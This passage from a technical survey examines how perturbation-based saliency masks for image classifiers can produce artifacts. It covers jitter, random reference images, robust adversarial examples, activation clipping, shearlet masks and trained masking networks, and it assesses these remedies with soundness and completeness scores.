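Fong and Vedaldi describe jitter in two ways. Their equation shifts the image while the mask stays fixed, and so does the version for the preservation objective in their *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes”*. In their implementation notes, they instead describe jittering the mask by an integer drawn from 0 to 3.

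For a linear classifier, pixel u's local contribution is its weight times the difference between the picture and the reference, c(u) = w(u)·(x(u) − r(u)). If the picture moves under a fixed mask and the reference is a constant colour, the average contribution behind mask value v is

w(v)·(x̄(v) − r)

where x̄ is the average of the shifted pictures. This blurs the picture but leaves the weights as they were. In a clear sky, x̄ is the same as x, so the search can still exploit every difference between neighbouring weights.

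If the mask moves over a fixed picture, each mask value covers a different pixel at each shift, and its average contribution is

c̄(v) = average of c(v + τ) over the shifts τ

This averages whole contributions, so it works on the sky too. In a linear model, therefore, only the version in the notes, not the one in the equation, protects against marks like those in the maypole picture.

Jitter can also move the masked picture as a whole. This averages only the weights, so it suppresses speckle on a plain sky, but not where the weights are even and the picture itself has fine texture, as in fur.

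Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* uses this third approach, but with reflections instead of shifts. The code implements the 2019 method of Fong and colleagues, so it doesn't show how the 2017 masks were made. Its "jitter" option flips the masked picture horizontally before it reaches the classifier. According to the documentation, this happens at random, but the code does it on every second step.

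In the earlier linear example, suppose the background is plain and its weights have random signs. With mirroring, the search can fully exploit a background pixel only if the weights at its position and at the mirrored position are both positive. That is true of a quarter of the background instead of half, so the artifact shrinks by about half. But an object on one side of the picture also loses some of its effect, because its mirror image is multiplied by different weights. A network that recognizes a dog facing either way would lose less of the real evidence. Transformations of this kind are most useful when they preserve the effect of the evidence but not that of the artifact.

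### Sixteen shifts in the linear example

If Fong and Vedaldi's notes mean separate horizontal and vertical draws, the mask has 16 possible positions. The size penalty in the linear example was 0.003 per hidden pixel.

Averaging 16 independent background contributions cuts their standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.001. Inside the object, all 16 contributions are +0.004, so the average stays at 0.004. Hiding a background mask value now improves the objective only if at least 15 of the 16 pixels it covers are positive, which happens about once in 3,900 cases. The search would hide about 12 mask values in the background, compared with 23,838 pixels without jitter. The score would fall by about 0.04 instead of 95.4.

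This calculation assumes that the shifts in the two directions are set separately. If a single integer sets both, the mask moves only along a diagonal and has four positions. All four pixels then have to be positive, which happens in 1 of 16 cases. The background would lower the score by about 12, more than the object does.

The size penalty also matters. With 16 shifts but a tenth of the penalty, the search would still hide about 40% of the background.

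Jitter can completely remove some regular patterns. When a strided layer creates contributions that repeat every two or four pixels, each 4 × 4 window contains the same mixture, so the mask can't separate the positive pixels from the negative ones. Deeper layers can create patterns with longer periods, which shifts of up to three pixels only weaken. A wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps 65% of its strength, and one that repeats every 16 keeps 91%.

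Irregular clumps also survive. If the background consists of square clumps, each with a random sign, mask jitter alone gives these results:

| Clump size | Background mask values hidden | Fall in average score from the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.03% | 0.04 |
| 2 × 2 | 2.6% | about 5 |
| 4 × 4 | 18% | about 33 |
| 8 × 8 | 33% | about 62 |

The object accounts for a drop of about 10, so the artifact is already more than three times as large with clumps of 4 × 4 pixels. A coarse grid with 8-pixel cells limited that artifact to 11.9.

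In a linear model, mask jitter is equivalent to a blur, because the average score over the 16 shifts equals the score for a single mask blurred with a 4 × 4 window. Fong and Vedaldi already blurred their enlarged mask with a Gaussian of width 5. Adding the jitter has about the same effect as widening that Gaussian to 5.1, so it should contribute very little compared with the coarse grid. Any larger benefit would have to come from the network's nonlinearity, for instance if a shift of one pixel breaks up a shape formed by the mask.

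Jitter also removes small details, as other blurs do. A one-pixel line fills a quarter of each window, so its pixels would need to contribute more than three times as much as object pixels to appear in the mask. A line of ordinary strength has to be four pixels wide to appear. The outline of a larger object becomes uncertain by a few pixels, and shifts of 0 to 3 pixels displace the mask by 1.5 pixels on average. The range given in the supplementary materials is symmetric around zero and avoids this displacement.

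### Random reference images

Dabkowski and Gal wanted to prevent masks from adapting to one way of removing evidence, so they drew a new reference each time they masked a picture while training their mask-producing network. Half the time the reference was a strongly blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise it was a random colour with added noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks, but give no separate measurement of its effect. They claim only that random colour and noise make it "slightly harder" to produce a reliable artifact.

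Gupta and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with those of a randomly chosen training picture, so the kept part of a bird might appear on top of a street or a dog. They minimized the average of −log f_c(x̂) over these backgrounds, plus the size penalty, so the mask has to keep enough of the bird for the classifier to recognize it despite the other picture.

In a linear model, neither method differs from using one fixed reference. The score of the masked picture is a weighted sum in which the reference appears only as (1−m)·r. Averaging over random references therefore replaces r with its mean:

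E[f(x̂)] = f(m·x + (1−m)·E[r])

In Gupta and colleagues' method, the average replacement image, E[r], is the average training image, which is probably close to a smooth grey. Pasting onto thousands of photographs would then give the same optimal mask as pasting onto that grey image.

The earlier patch of sky differed from its blurred copy by 1 brightness level and from a constant grey by 80. If the random colours in Dabkowski and Gal's mixture average to that grey, the sky differs from the mixture's mean by 40.5 levels. The mask can then draw patterns on the sky with about half the contrast possible with a constant colour, but about 40 times the contrast possible with blur alone.

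Redrawing the reference has one advantage even in a linear model, because it keeps the search from exploiting chance features of a single noise image. A constant colour equal to the average of the noise would also prevent this.

Random references can outperform their own average only if the classifier or the objective is nonlinear. Gupta and colleagues' objective is nonlinear because it uses a logarithm. Suppose one mask gives the class a probability of 0.5 on every background, while another gives 0.99 on half of the backgrounds and 0.01 on the rest. The average probability is 0.5 for both, but the average of −log f_c is 0.69 for the first mask and 2.31 for the second, so the objective strongly favours the first. An artifact that needs a uniform grey surround would often fail on a street or a forest, and the logarithm penalizes each failure heavily.

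Filling in the hidden pixels from random pictures also makes it harder to use the positions of those hidden pixels as a signal. Grey pixels stand out from a photograph, and their arrangement can form a shape. Pixels from another photograph are less conspicuous.

Nonlinearity doesn't always help, though. A detector might respond only to the part of the contrast between a kept pixel and a hidden one that exceeds 50 brightness levels. With the sky at 200 and a constant reference of 120, it always outputs 30. If the reference is instead equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 255, the detector responds only 59% of the time, but its average output rises to 44. In this case, random replacement makes a mask that draws edges less reliable but more effective on average.

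In Gupta and colleagues' tests, replacing hidden areas with random pictures scored better than replacing them with grey, but soundness (how well a method avoids justifying wrong labels) fell sharply when they weakened the TV penalty or stopped using a coarse mask. The mask that got a bird classified as a "frog" shows more directly that random replacement can fail to prevent artifacts. They had optimized it over random backgrounds, yet it also worked when the hidden areas were grey, so the artifact carried over to a different kind of reference.

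To test their masks, Fong and Vedaldi blurred the finished masks further, turned them into binary masks at a range of thresholds, and used them to replace parts of 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three, and they concluded that the masks mark the right regions and generalize to other ways of removing content. The test rules out patterns that depend on exact mask values or on blur. It is weaker evidence that the masks mark the right regions, because hiding a large enough region can lower the class probability wherever that region lies. A comparison with regions of the same shape in random positions would have been more informative.

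Random backgrounds also change what the mask explains. The kept part of a bird has to score higher than whatever is in the background photograph, so the mask may grow until the bird scores higher than the contents of a typical training photograph. The mask is then no longer the smallest region that is sufficient by itself, and it would probably change if the backgrounds came from another dataset.

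### Attacks that survive random changes

The main objection to jitter and random references is that a search can adapt to the random changes too. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built attacks this way on purpose. Earlier attacks often stopped working after a slight change of angle or viewpoint, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that real systems might be safe. Athalye and colleagues included the changes in the optimization:

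maximize over x′: E_t[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, t is a random transformation, and d measures how different the two transformed images look. At each step the attacker draws new transformations, calculates the gradient through them and adjusts x′. A mask search with jitter follows the same procedure, with the shift as t and the size of the mask in place of d.

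They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They then applied new random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and noise to the attacked pictures. The classifier gave these pictures the target label 96.4% of the time on average. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% on the original pictures to 0.9% on the attacked ones.

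Athalye and colleagues also changed the surface patterns of three-dimensional objects. In simulation, 200 such attacks produced the chosen label in 83.4% of views. A classifier then labelled their 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and their 3D-printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100.

These transformations are far more severe than a shift of three pixels, so surviving jitter is a weak test of whether a pattern is evidence. Masks can't choose colours as these attacks do, but a deletion mask has an easier task. It only has to lower the score of the original label, while the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label.

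Averaging still makes artifacts harder to produce. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the picture. For example, a picture needs a smaller change to withstand rotation of up to 30° than to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In a mask search, a larger artifact incurs a larger size penalty, and the user is more likely to notice it. Our linear example shows the same tendency, since jitter removed isolated pixels but left clumps about as wide as the range of shifts. Widening the range would remove those clumps too, but it would also remove any evidence of the same size.

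### Has the artifact gone, or is the search just noisy?

In a mask search, random sampling changes the average gradient, which determines the best mask. It also adds noise to each step, which only affects how the search reaches that mask. If the noise keeps a short search from reaching an artifact, a longer search may still find it.

In the linear model, random references only add noise. Suppose the sky differs from the average reference by 80 levels and the random references vary around that average with a standard deviation of 60. In a single step, the noise in a pixel's contribution is 75% as large as the contribution. Averaged over 300 steps, the noise falls to about 4%, so the search would still find nearly all the artifacts it would find with a constant reference.

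The optimizer can delay artifacts. Fong and Vedaldi used Adam, which roughly divides the average of recent gradients by their typical size, so mask values with inconsistent gradients move more slowly. Under mask jitter with one random shift per step, a mask value inside the object has the same gradient every time. At their learning rate of 0.1, it could go from kept to hidden in about 10 steps. A background value with 15 positive pixels out of 16 would move a quarter as fast and take about 40 steps. Stopping after 20 steps would make the mask look much cleaner than the objective justifies, but Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps.

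One can tell the two effects apart by averaging several random samples at every step and running the search for longer. If the speckle returns, the noise was only slowing it down. Using all 16 shifts at every step would take 4,800 runs of the classifier instead of 300, and it is impossible to try every random photograph. Athalye and colleagues also had to limit computation with their three-dimensional objects. They averaged 40 views per step, but reused up to 80% of them from the previous step because new ones took a lot of computing.

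### Averaging over many masks

A researcher can also produce many masks and average them, instead of making one mask work under many conditions. Sagemüller and Verdier suggest that this helps because stable masks tend to agree, while adversarial ones differ. They point to *RISE*, which averages many random masks, and to the code of Fong and colleagues, which optimizes separate masks of several sizes. In their view, the approach mostly averages out the contributions of adversarial masks rather than avoiding such masks. Each mask still has to be smooth, or the adversarial contributions overwhelm the rest and the average looks like noise.

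The linear example suggests why. Suppose each mask hides exactly 2,500 positive pixels, chosen at random from the 26,338 available. Over many masks, each object pixel is hidden 9.5% of the time, only about twice the average rate of 4.7% for background pixels, half of which are positive. With ten masks, the random variation at a single object pixel is about as large as its average, so the object would be hard to see without further smoothing.

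Averaging can't remove an artifact that every search finds. When the linear example uses the size penalty of 0.003 instead of a fixed number of pixels, it has only one best mask, which includes the speckle, and every search returns it. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that a mask marks evidence.

An average of several masks also lacks the clear meaning of a single mask. In a photograph of several seals, one preservation mask may keep one seal's face and another mask may keep a different one. Each face is sufficient for the classifier to recognize a seal, but the average of the masks shows several half-transparent faces. Nobody has tested that image with the classifier, and it may not be sufficient.

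Masks often differ between runs even without jitter. Kang, Jung and Lee (2019), in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, searched for regions whose blurring raises the score of a chosen class. They used 28 × 28 masks with size and TV penalties, and got different masks each time they repeated the search on the same picture. They suspect the softmax is the cause, because it makes a class's probability depend on the other classes' scores too. When they added a term that made the search focus either on the chosen class's own score or on the others, the masks became consistent. Fong (2019), in the supplement to the extremal perturbations paper, also notes that some masks from the 2017 method are unstable.

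Jitter and random references add another source of variation, since each run draws different samples. A user who computes only one mask can't see this variation. Repeating the search with different random draws shows which parts of the mask depend on them, but each repeat takes about 300 more classifier runs.

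## Can artifacts be blocked without smoothing the mask?

A smooth mask can't follow the wires of a fence or mark a lesion a few pixels wide, so the remedies described so far remove some evidence along with the artifacts. Researchers have also tried to control artifacts elsewhere: inside the classifier, in how a program splits the image into parts before masking it, and in a second network that learns to draw the masks.

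### Limiting what a masked picture can activate

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) uses masks that are even less constrained than the free masks above. They have a separate value for each colour of each pixel, or 150,528 values for a 224 × 224 picture, and no smoothness penalty. The reference is a constant grey, the average colour of the training data.

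Their defence acts on the classifier's neurons. A neuron in a convolutional network computes a weighted sum of its inputs at one location and passes it through a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Wagner and colleagues treat it as a sign that a feature, such as an edge or part of an object, is present at that location. A neuron may be active on the masked picture only if it was active on the original, and no more strongly:

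0 ≤ h_i(x̂) ≤ h_i(x) if h_i(x) ≥ 0

h_i(x) ≤ h_i(x̂) ≤ 0 otherwise

Here h_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on the original picture, and h_i(x̂) is its activation on the masked one. The constraint applies after every nonlinearity except in the final classification layer. To draw a barn on plain ground, a mask would have to activate neurons that were inactive there in the original picture, which the constraint forbids.

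One way to enforce this is a penalty, but a penalty needs a weight that someone has to choose. Another is an extra layer that cuts excessive activations back, but this would change the network that the mask is meant to explain. Wagner and colleagues instead change only the gradient calculation:

γ_i = γ̄_i · [h_i(x̂) ≤ max(0, h_i(x))] · [h_i(x̂) ≥ min(0, h_i(x))]

The signal γ̄_i arrives at neuron i from the later layers, and γ_i is what the neuron passes back towards the picture. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's activation was 3 on the original picture. If its activation is 2 on the masked picture, the search can use its signal as usual. If it is 3.5, the new rule blocks the signal, so the search gains nothing by pushing the activation higher. A ReLU neuron with zero activation on the original never passes a signal back, because the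 ReLU blocks the signal if the activation stays at zero and the new rule blocks it if the neuron becomes active.

The clipping is weaker than the constraint itself because it removes the optimization pressure to create new features but doesn't make them impossible. The classifier still computes its output in the usual way, so an activation can exceed its limit as a side effect of other changes to the mask, and nothing then brings it back under the limit.

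### A limousine in a picture of a lizard

Wagner and colleagues tested the defence by searching for explanations that shouldn't exist. In one case, they looked for a mask that would make the network VGG16 classify a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a limousine. The search started with an entirely grey image and restored the picture's pixels wherever this raised the probability of "limousine". The image stayed grey with the defence, but without it the search produced mostly artificial structures, which VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1.

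They also searched for "agama", the correct label. The defended search restored a recognizable lizard, while the undefended one restored far fewer pixels. They suspect the undefended search needed so few because it added structures of its own.

For a larger test, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and set the target to the class the network considered least likely. They dropped the size penalty to make the task as easy as possible. They then repeated the test with a completely black picture and 998 target classes. With a grey reference, a mask can create patterns on a black picture by restoring the black only in some places. The table gives the share of searches that produced the target class.

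| Classifier | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, defended | Black picture, no defence | Black picture, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The two successes on VGG16 photographs had low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues assume that those pictures contained some real evidence for the target.

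The results without the defence show that a mask producing the wrong class existed every time. Those masks still exist with the defence on, because the classifier is the same, but the clipped gradient doesn't lead the search to them. The defence is enough for someone who only uses this search, but the results don't cover masks found in another way.

### Artifacts that only lower activations

In all these tests, the search had to raise the probability of an absent class, which normally requires new activations. A deletion mask only has to lower a score, which it can do without activating anything.

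The constraint can fail to block any of an artifact, as the earlier linear example shows. Suppose we rewrite that classifier with two hidden neurons. The first adds up the positive contributions and has an activation of 105.4. The second adds up the sizes of the negative ones and has an activation of 95.4. The score is the difference, 10. The free deletion mask hides every positive pixel, so the first neuron falls to 0, the second stays at 95.4, and the score falls to −95.4. Neither neuron exceeds its original activation, so the constraint allows the whole artifact. It also allows the free preservation mask, which reduces the second neuron to 0 and raises the score to 105.4.

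A deeper network offers more protection. If a third hidden neuron computed the difference between the first two, its limit would be 10, and a preservation mask would gain nothing by exceeding that. But a deletion mask could still bring this neuron to 0 by hiding any 2,500 positive pixels.

This may have happened in some of the published deletion masks. The ResNet50 masks show a fine grid, which also appears more faintly outside the object. Wagner and colleagues leave the grid to future research, but the strided layers that Herdt and colleagues studied could produce such a pattern. The grid may reflect a real sensitivity of the network, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the photograph.

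Wagner and colleagues' masks also did very well on a deletion test like the one Herdt and colleagues used, scored here by the area under the class-probability curve, where lower is better. For ResNet50 the area was 0.064, compared with 0.108 for *RISE*, the best of the other methods. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the masks' fine detail. But they had optimized the masks to lower the same classifier's score with the same grey reference, so an artifact that lowers the score would also do well on this test.

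A colour test gives better evidence that the masks can reveal something true. Preservation masks for school buses mostly kept yellow, while those for minivans kept edges and often lost the colour. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of unmasked pictures. On average, 8.3% of the 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans. This confirms that colour mattered more for school buses than for minivans, as the masks had indicated, but it doesn't confirm which pixels mattered.

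The fine detail also helped with photographs of the retina, where some signs of diabetic eye disease cover only a few pixels. In 89 pictures marked by experts, Wagner and colleagues counted a lesion as found if the mask overlapped the marked area by at least half. Their masks detected the smallest lesions, called red small dots, with a sensitivity of 86.0%, compared with 50% for an earlier method with coarser maps. The earlier method did better on the other three kinds of lesion. For haemorrhages, for instance, its sensitivity was 97.2%, against 90.5% for the masks. Sensitivity ignores false alarms, so these figures don't show how much healthy tissue the masks marked.

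### Where the constraint is hard to apply

Clipping can also hide real effects. Part of an image may suppress a neuron, so masking that part makes the neuron more active. Clipping excludes this response from the search, even if it is important to how the classifier works.

The method needs the activation of every hidden neuron, so it cannot be used with classifiers that return only their scores. A TV penalty or a coarse grid does not need these activations, because both act on the mask.

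Wagner and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and transformers pose a further problem. In attention, each output is a weighted sum over all the patches, with weights that depend on the picture (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2024, *HyenaPixel*). In standard attention these weights add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose two patches carry the values 0 and 4 and each has a weight of 0.5, so the sum is 2. If hiding the first patch cuts its weight to 0.1, the second patch's weight rises to 0.9 and the sum to 3.6, although the second patch hasn't changed. A limit of 2 on this sum would therefore block a mask that simply hides the first patch. Without a limit, though, a mask could change the output by redirecting attention.

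### Masking edges instead of pixels

Kolek and colleagues, whose free mask produced the artificial barn, also developed a method that masks the picture's shearlet transform instead of its pixels. The transform breaks a picture into many small wave-like patterns, each with its own position, size and direction. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that measures how strongly the pattern appears in the picture. Coefficients are large where a pattern lines up with a sharp change in brightness, and small patterns in smooth areas have coefficients near zero. A program can rebuild the picture from all the coefficients.

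Many shearlets are long and narrow, so a few of them can describe an edge. Wavelets are an older set of patterns with only three orientations (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), and they need more coefficients to follow a slanted or curved edge. Kolek and colleagues built a version of their method for each set of patterns, called ShearletX and WaveletX.

Their mask m has one value per coefficient instead of one per pixel. For a 256 × 256 picture, ShearletX has 49 mask values for every pixel, or about 3.2 million. If S is the transform, S⁻¹ its inverse and u random noise, the search solves

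maximize over m: E_u[ f_c( S⁻¹( m·S(x) + (1−m)·u ) ) ] − λ₁·‖m‖₁ − λ₂·‖S⁻¹( m·S(x) )‖₁

The first term is the average class probability when noise replaces the hidden coefficients. The noise matches the typical size of the coefficients at each scale and direction. The λ₁ term limits how many coefficients the mask keeps. The λ₂ term penalizes the sum of the pixel values in the picture that the kept coefficients produce, which removes blurry areas the classifier doesn't need. An earlier wavelet method without this term left such areas behind, and they were hard to interpret.

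A ShearletX mask can separate objects that overlap or lie close together. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and left out the child, while the six other methods in the comparison didn't separate the two effectively. This detail takes more computing time. With a small classifier, ShearletX took 54 seconds per picture, compared with 12 for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues and 8 for WaveletX.

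### What the edge theorem guarantees

Kolek and colleagues equate artifacts with artificial edges. They define an edge as a point and a direction in which the picture isn't smooth. To try to exclude artifacts, they prove that masking shearlet coefficients creates no new edges in a continuous picture, which has unlimited resolution.

The proof uses the rate at which coefficients fall towards zero as their patterns shrink. Around a smooth point, the coefficients of patterns of size a fall faster than any power of a, while at an edge they fall more slowly. Multiplying a coefficient by a mask value between 0 and 1 cannot increase its magnitude, so coefficients that fell quickly before masking still do, and the point stays smooth.

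The argument assumes that transforming the masked picture again gives back exactly the masked coefficients. Shearlets describe a picture with far more coefficients than it needs, and most sets of coefficients don't belong to any picture, so a second transform will generally return different numbers. The theorem may still be true, but this step needs more justification. The wavelet version avoids the problem because its patterns form an orthonormal basis, in which every coefficient is independent of the others.

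Digital pictures also have a smallest possible pattern, so a result about ever smaller patterns applies to them only approximately. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 6, 6 and 4. Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, describe it by its average of 6, a coarse difference of 1 that separates the two halves, and a fine difference of 1 within each half. If a mask removes the coarse difference, the row becomes 7, 5, 7 and 5. The two middle pixels were equal and now differ by 2. Smoother wavelets would spread this change over more pixels but wouldn't always hide it. In practice, the new masks had far lower hallucination scores than free pixel masks, so artificial edges seem to be much rarer.

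But a mask can create artifacts without adding edges. Foliage, fur and brick walls already contain many edges, and a mask can keep the ones that happen to form a useful shape and weaken the rest. The resulting picture shows a shape that wasn't in the original, built from the original's own edges.

The imbalance in our linear example can also occur with shearlet coefficients, because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of them. The search can keep the coefficients with large positive contributions and drop the negative ones that used to cancel them. The protection is strongest in a clear sky, where the fine coefficients are close to zero and masking them changes little, so it would help much less with a tree than with the maypole.

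The theorem also applies to the picture made from the kept coefficients alone, which is the one the user sees. During the search, the classifier scores a different picture, in which noise replaces the other coefficients and can add edges.

### Training a network to draw the masks

Dabkowski and Gal trained one masking network for each classifier, using 250,000 images. The trained network masks a new image without querying the classifier, so it can't search for artifacts that fool the classifier on that image. They argue that the masking network also acts as a regularizer, because its structure makes some patterns more likely than others, but concede that it could in theory still learn adversarial masks.

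In the linear example, if the reference is black, each pixel's contribution is its weight times its brightness. Brightness is never negative, so the contribution has the same sign as the weight in every picture, and the same speckle works on all of them. A masking network would only have to learn that one pattern. Real classifiers are less uniform, but Jalwana and colleagues found single patterns that pushed hundreds of photographs towards a chosen class. Training on many pictures discourages tricks that work on only one of them, but the network can still learn tricks specific to the classifier.

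In addition to training the network, Dabkowski and Gal kept a TV penalty, used random reference images, and had the network produce each mask at a quarter of the picture's width and height before enlarging it. Their sharp masks therefore don't show how much the training alone suppressed artifacts.

A masking network can also learn a shortcut. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave theirs the correct label, it ignored the label and masked the main object. They fixed this by supplying a false label 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. The network could still learn a similar but less obvious shortcut if the evidence is usually on the object, masking the object even in the rare picture where the classifier relied on the background.

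Phang and colleagues warn that a masking network can exploit the weaknesses of a fixed classifier. They compared using a fixed classifier with continuing to train the classifier on masked images. In the second setup, the masking network is trained against classifiers drawn from a pool of 30 earlier versions.

For an objective that combined preservation with deletion, Phang and colleagues measured how well a box around the mask matched the labelled box, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 23.6 with the fixed classifier and 64.7 with the pool. The masks for the fixed classifier were also much smaller, keeping 11.6% of the picture on average instead of 52.1%. These results fit the idea that the masking network had found tricks, but a small mask may also mark a small part that is sufficient for classification, such as a seal's whiskers. When they changed the deletion part to make the classifier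 uncertain instead of lowering its score for the correct class, the box-matching scores were much closer, at 53.7 with the fixed classifier and 63.0 with the pool.

Training a mask against a pool of classifiers also changes what the mask explains. Phang and colleagues point out that such a mask tries to cover every region that any classifier might use, so it may explain one specific classifier poorly. If only the classifier under study relies on the snow around a polar bear, training against other classifiers could remove the snow from the mask.

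A trained masking network doesn't necessarily provide fine detail either. Phang and colleagues' networks take the classifier's internal activations as input. With the pool, the networks' localization error was 35.2% when they used only the last layer, a 7 × 7 grid, and 71.9% when they used the much finer first layer.

### When the mask contains the answer

Training the classifier and the masking network together can also lead the masking network to encode the class in the mask. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods in which one network, the selector, chooses which pixels to keep and another, the predictor, learns to classify what remains. On handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy when the selector kept a single pixel. One pixel shows little more than ink or background, so its value can't distinguish ten digits. The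 selector had recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

A 28 × 28 picture has 784 pixel positions, far more than the ten that such a code needs. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selector keeps at most one pixel if the picture fully determines the label, there are no more classes than pixels, and the penalty grows with the number of pixels kept. The mask then encodes the label without showing any of the evidence for it.

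Joint training can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart injury. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray is. A selector can pick the scan or the X-ray and omit the blood test, because its choice already reveals the test result to the predictor. In three artificial datasets with this structure, the joint methods selected the deciding feature only 24% to 62% of the time, although it mattered in every case.

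Their remedy is to train the predictor on random masks that keep each pixel with a probability of one half. The positions of the kept pixels then contain no information about the label, so the predictor can't learn a code. When such a predictor classified L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%. Jethani and colleagues also trained a new selector, REAL-X, with such a predictor. Its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with a separately trained one.

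These results don't apply directly to Dabkowski and Gal, because their classifier was fixed and couldn't learn a code. It could still respond to a mask's shape by accident, like the classifier that mistook a masked bird for a frog. Phang and colleagues' pool of classifiers is closer to the risky case because the classifiers keep learning from masked pictures. Their masks cover much of the labelled objects, so they aren't bare codes like L2X's single pixel, but the outline of a large mask could still reveal the class.

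Random masks only partly solve the problem of explaining an existing classifier. They keep the predictor from learning to decode a label from the choice of pixels, but that predictor is a new network, trained to predict the label from whatever pixels remain. If it can predict the label from a selection, the selected pixels contain real information about the label, but the original classifier may have used other information.

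## How can one tell an artifact from evidence, and which remedies pass?

Nobody can look up which pixels a classifier relied on, so researchers test masks indirectly. They can use a method to search for a mask that explains an answer the classifier didn't give. If the method finds one, its masks for the right answer need more scrutiny too. Researchers can also check for structure that the masking added, or hide the marked region in a different way. The choice of test matters because some widely used scores rank the roughest masks first.

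### Can the method justify a wrong label?

Gupta and colleagues borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. For a saliency method, the statements have the form "the classifier gives this picture label c", and the probability f_c(x) measures how true each one is. A complete method finds a convincing mask for every label the classifier assigns, and a sound method finds none for any other label.

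To measure how convincing a mask is, a program starts with a grey picture, restores the original pixels in the order of their mask values, and records the probability of c after each step. The average of these probabilities is g_c. The two scores compare it with the probability for the full picture:

completeness: α_c = min{ max(g_c, ε₁) / f_c(x), 1 }

soundness: β_c = min{ max(f_c(x), ε₂) / g_c, 1 }

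Completeness drops below 1 when the model assigns label c a lower probability on the masked pictures than on the full picture, and soundness drops below 1 when it assigns a higher one. The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with negligible probabilities. For each picture, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest completeness and the lowest soundness over the labels, then average over pictures.

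One of their examples is a photograph that the classifier labels "desk" with a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" with 0.13. They compare two of their own masks, which differ only in the weight of the total-variation (TV) penalty, with one from Phang and colleagues' masking network. With both thresholds at zero, the results are:

| Mask | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
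|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

(The ratios use unrounded probabilities, so they differ slightly from ratios of the rounded figures.) The weaker penalty's masks score best on completeness, but the same search also more than doubles the probability of "desktop computer", which only the soundness score reflects.

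Even with a TV penalty, the mask for "frog" on a picture of a bird reached a g of 0.71, compared with about 0.90 for the mask for "bird". With ε₂ at 0.001, the soundness for "frog" is only 0.0014. A mask for "cat" on a picture of a ship reached 0.18, so the problem varies a lot between pictures.

### Which remedies improve soundness?

The main comparison by Gupta and colleagues uses a ResNet-50 classifier and 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their full method enlarges a 56 × 56 mask to full size, uses a TV weight of 0.01, and replaces hidden pixels with those of random training pictures. Three variants each change one of these settings.

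| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Without enlargement (224 × 224 mask) | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| A tenth of the TV weight | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Grey replacement | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob at the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Weakening either kind of smoothing lowers soundness by about 0.2 or more and raises completeness by no more than 0.03. Random replacement pictures mainly help completeness, even though the test itself uses grey, which should favor masks optimized on grey. One possible reason is that a small region is enough on an empty background, so the search does not need to rank the other pixels, but the test goes on to reveal all of them.

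Fong and Vedaldi's method scores below random maps on soundness, although it has a TV penalty and a coarse grid. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Gupta and colleagues adapted a popular reimplementation with small deviations from the original paper, and because the method produces deletion masks, whereas the test reveals pixels. A deletion search also has almost nothing to lower when a label's probability is already near zero, so its mask for that label may mean very little.

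In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues separate the effects of the two kinds of smoothing. They use a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and consider only the two most probable labels.

| Smoothing | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 56 × 56 grid | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| TV penalty | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

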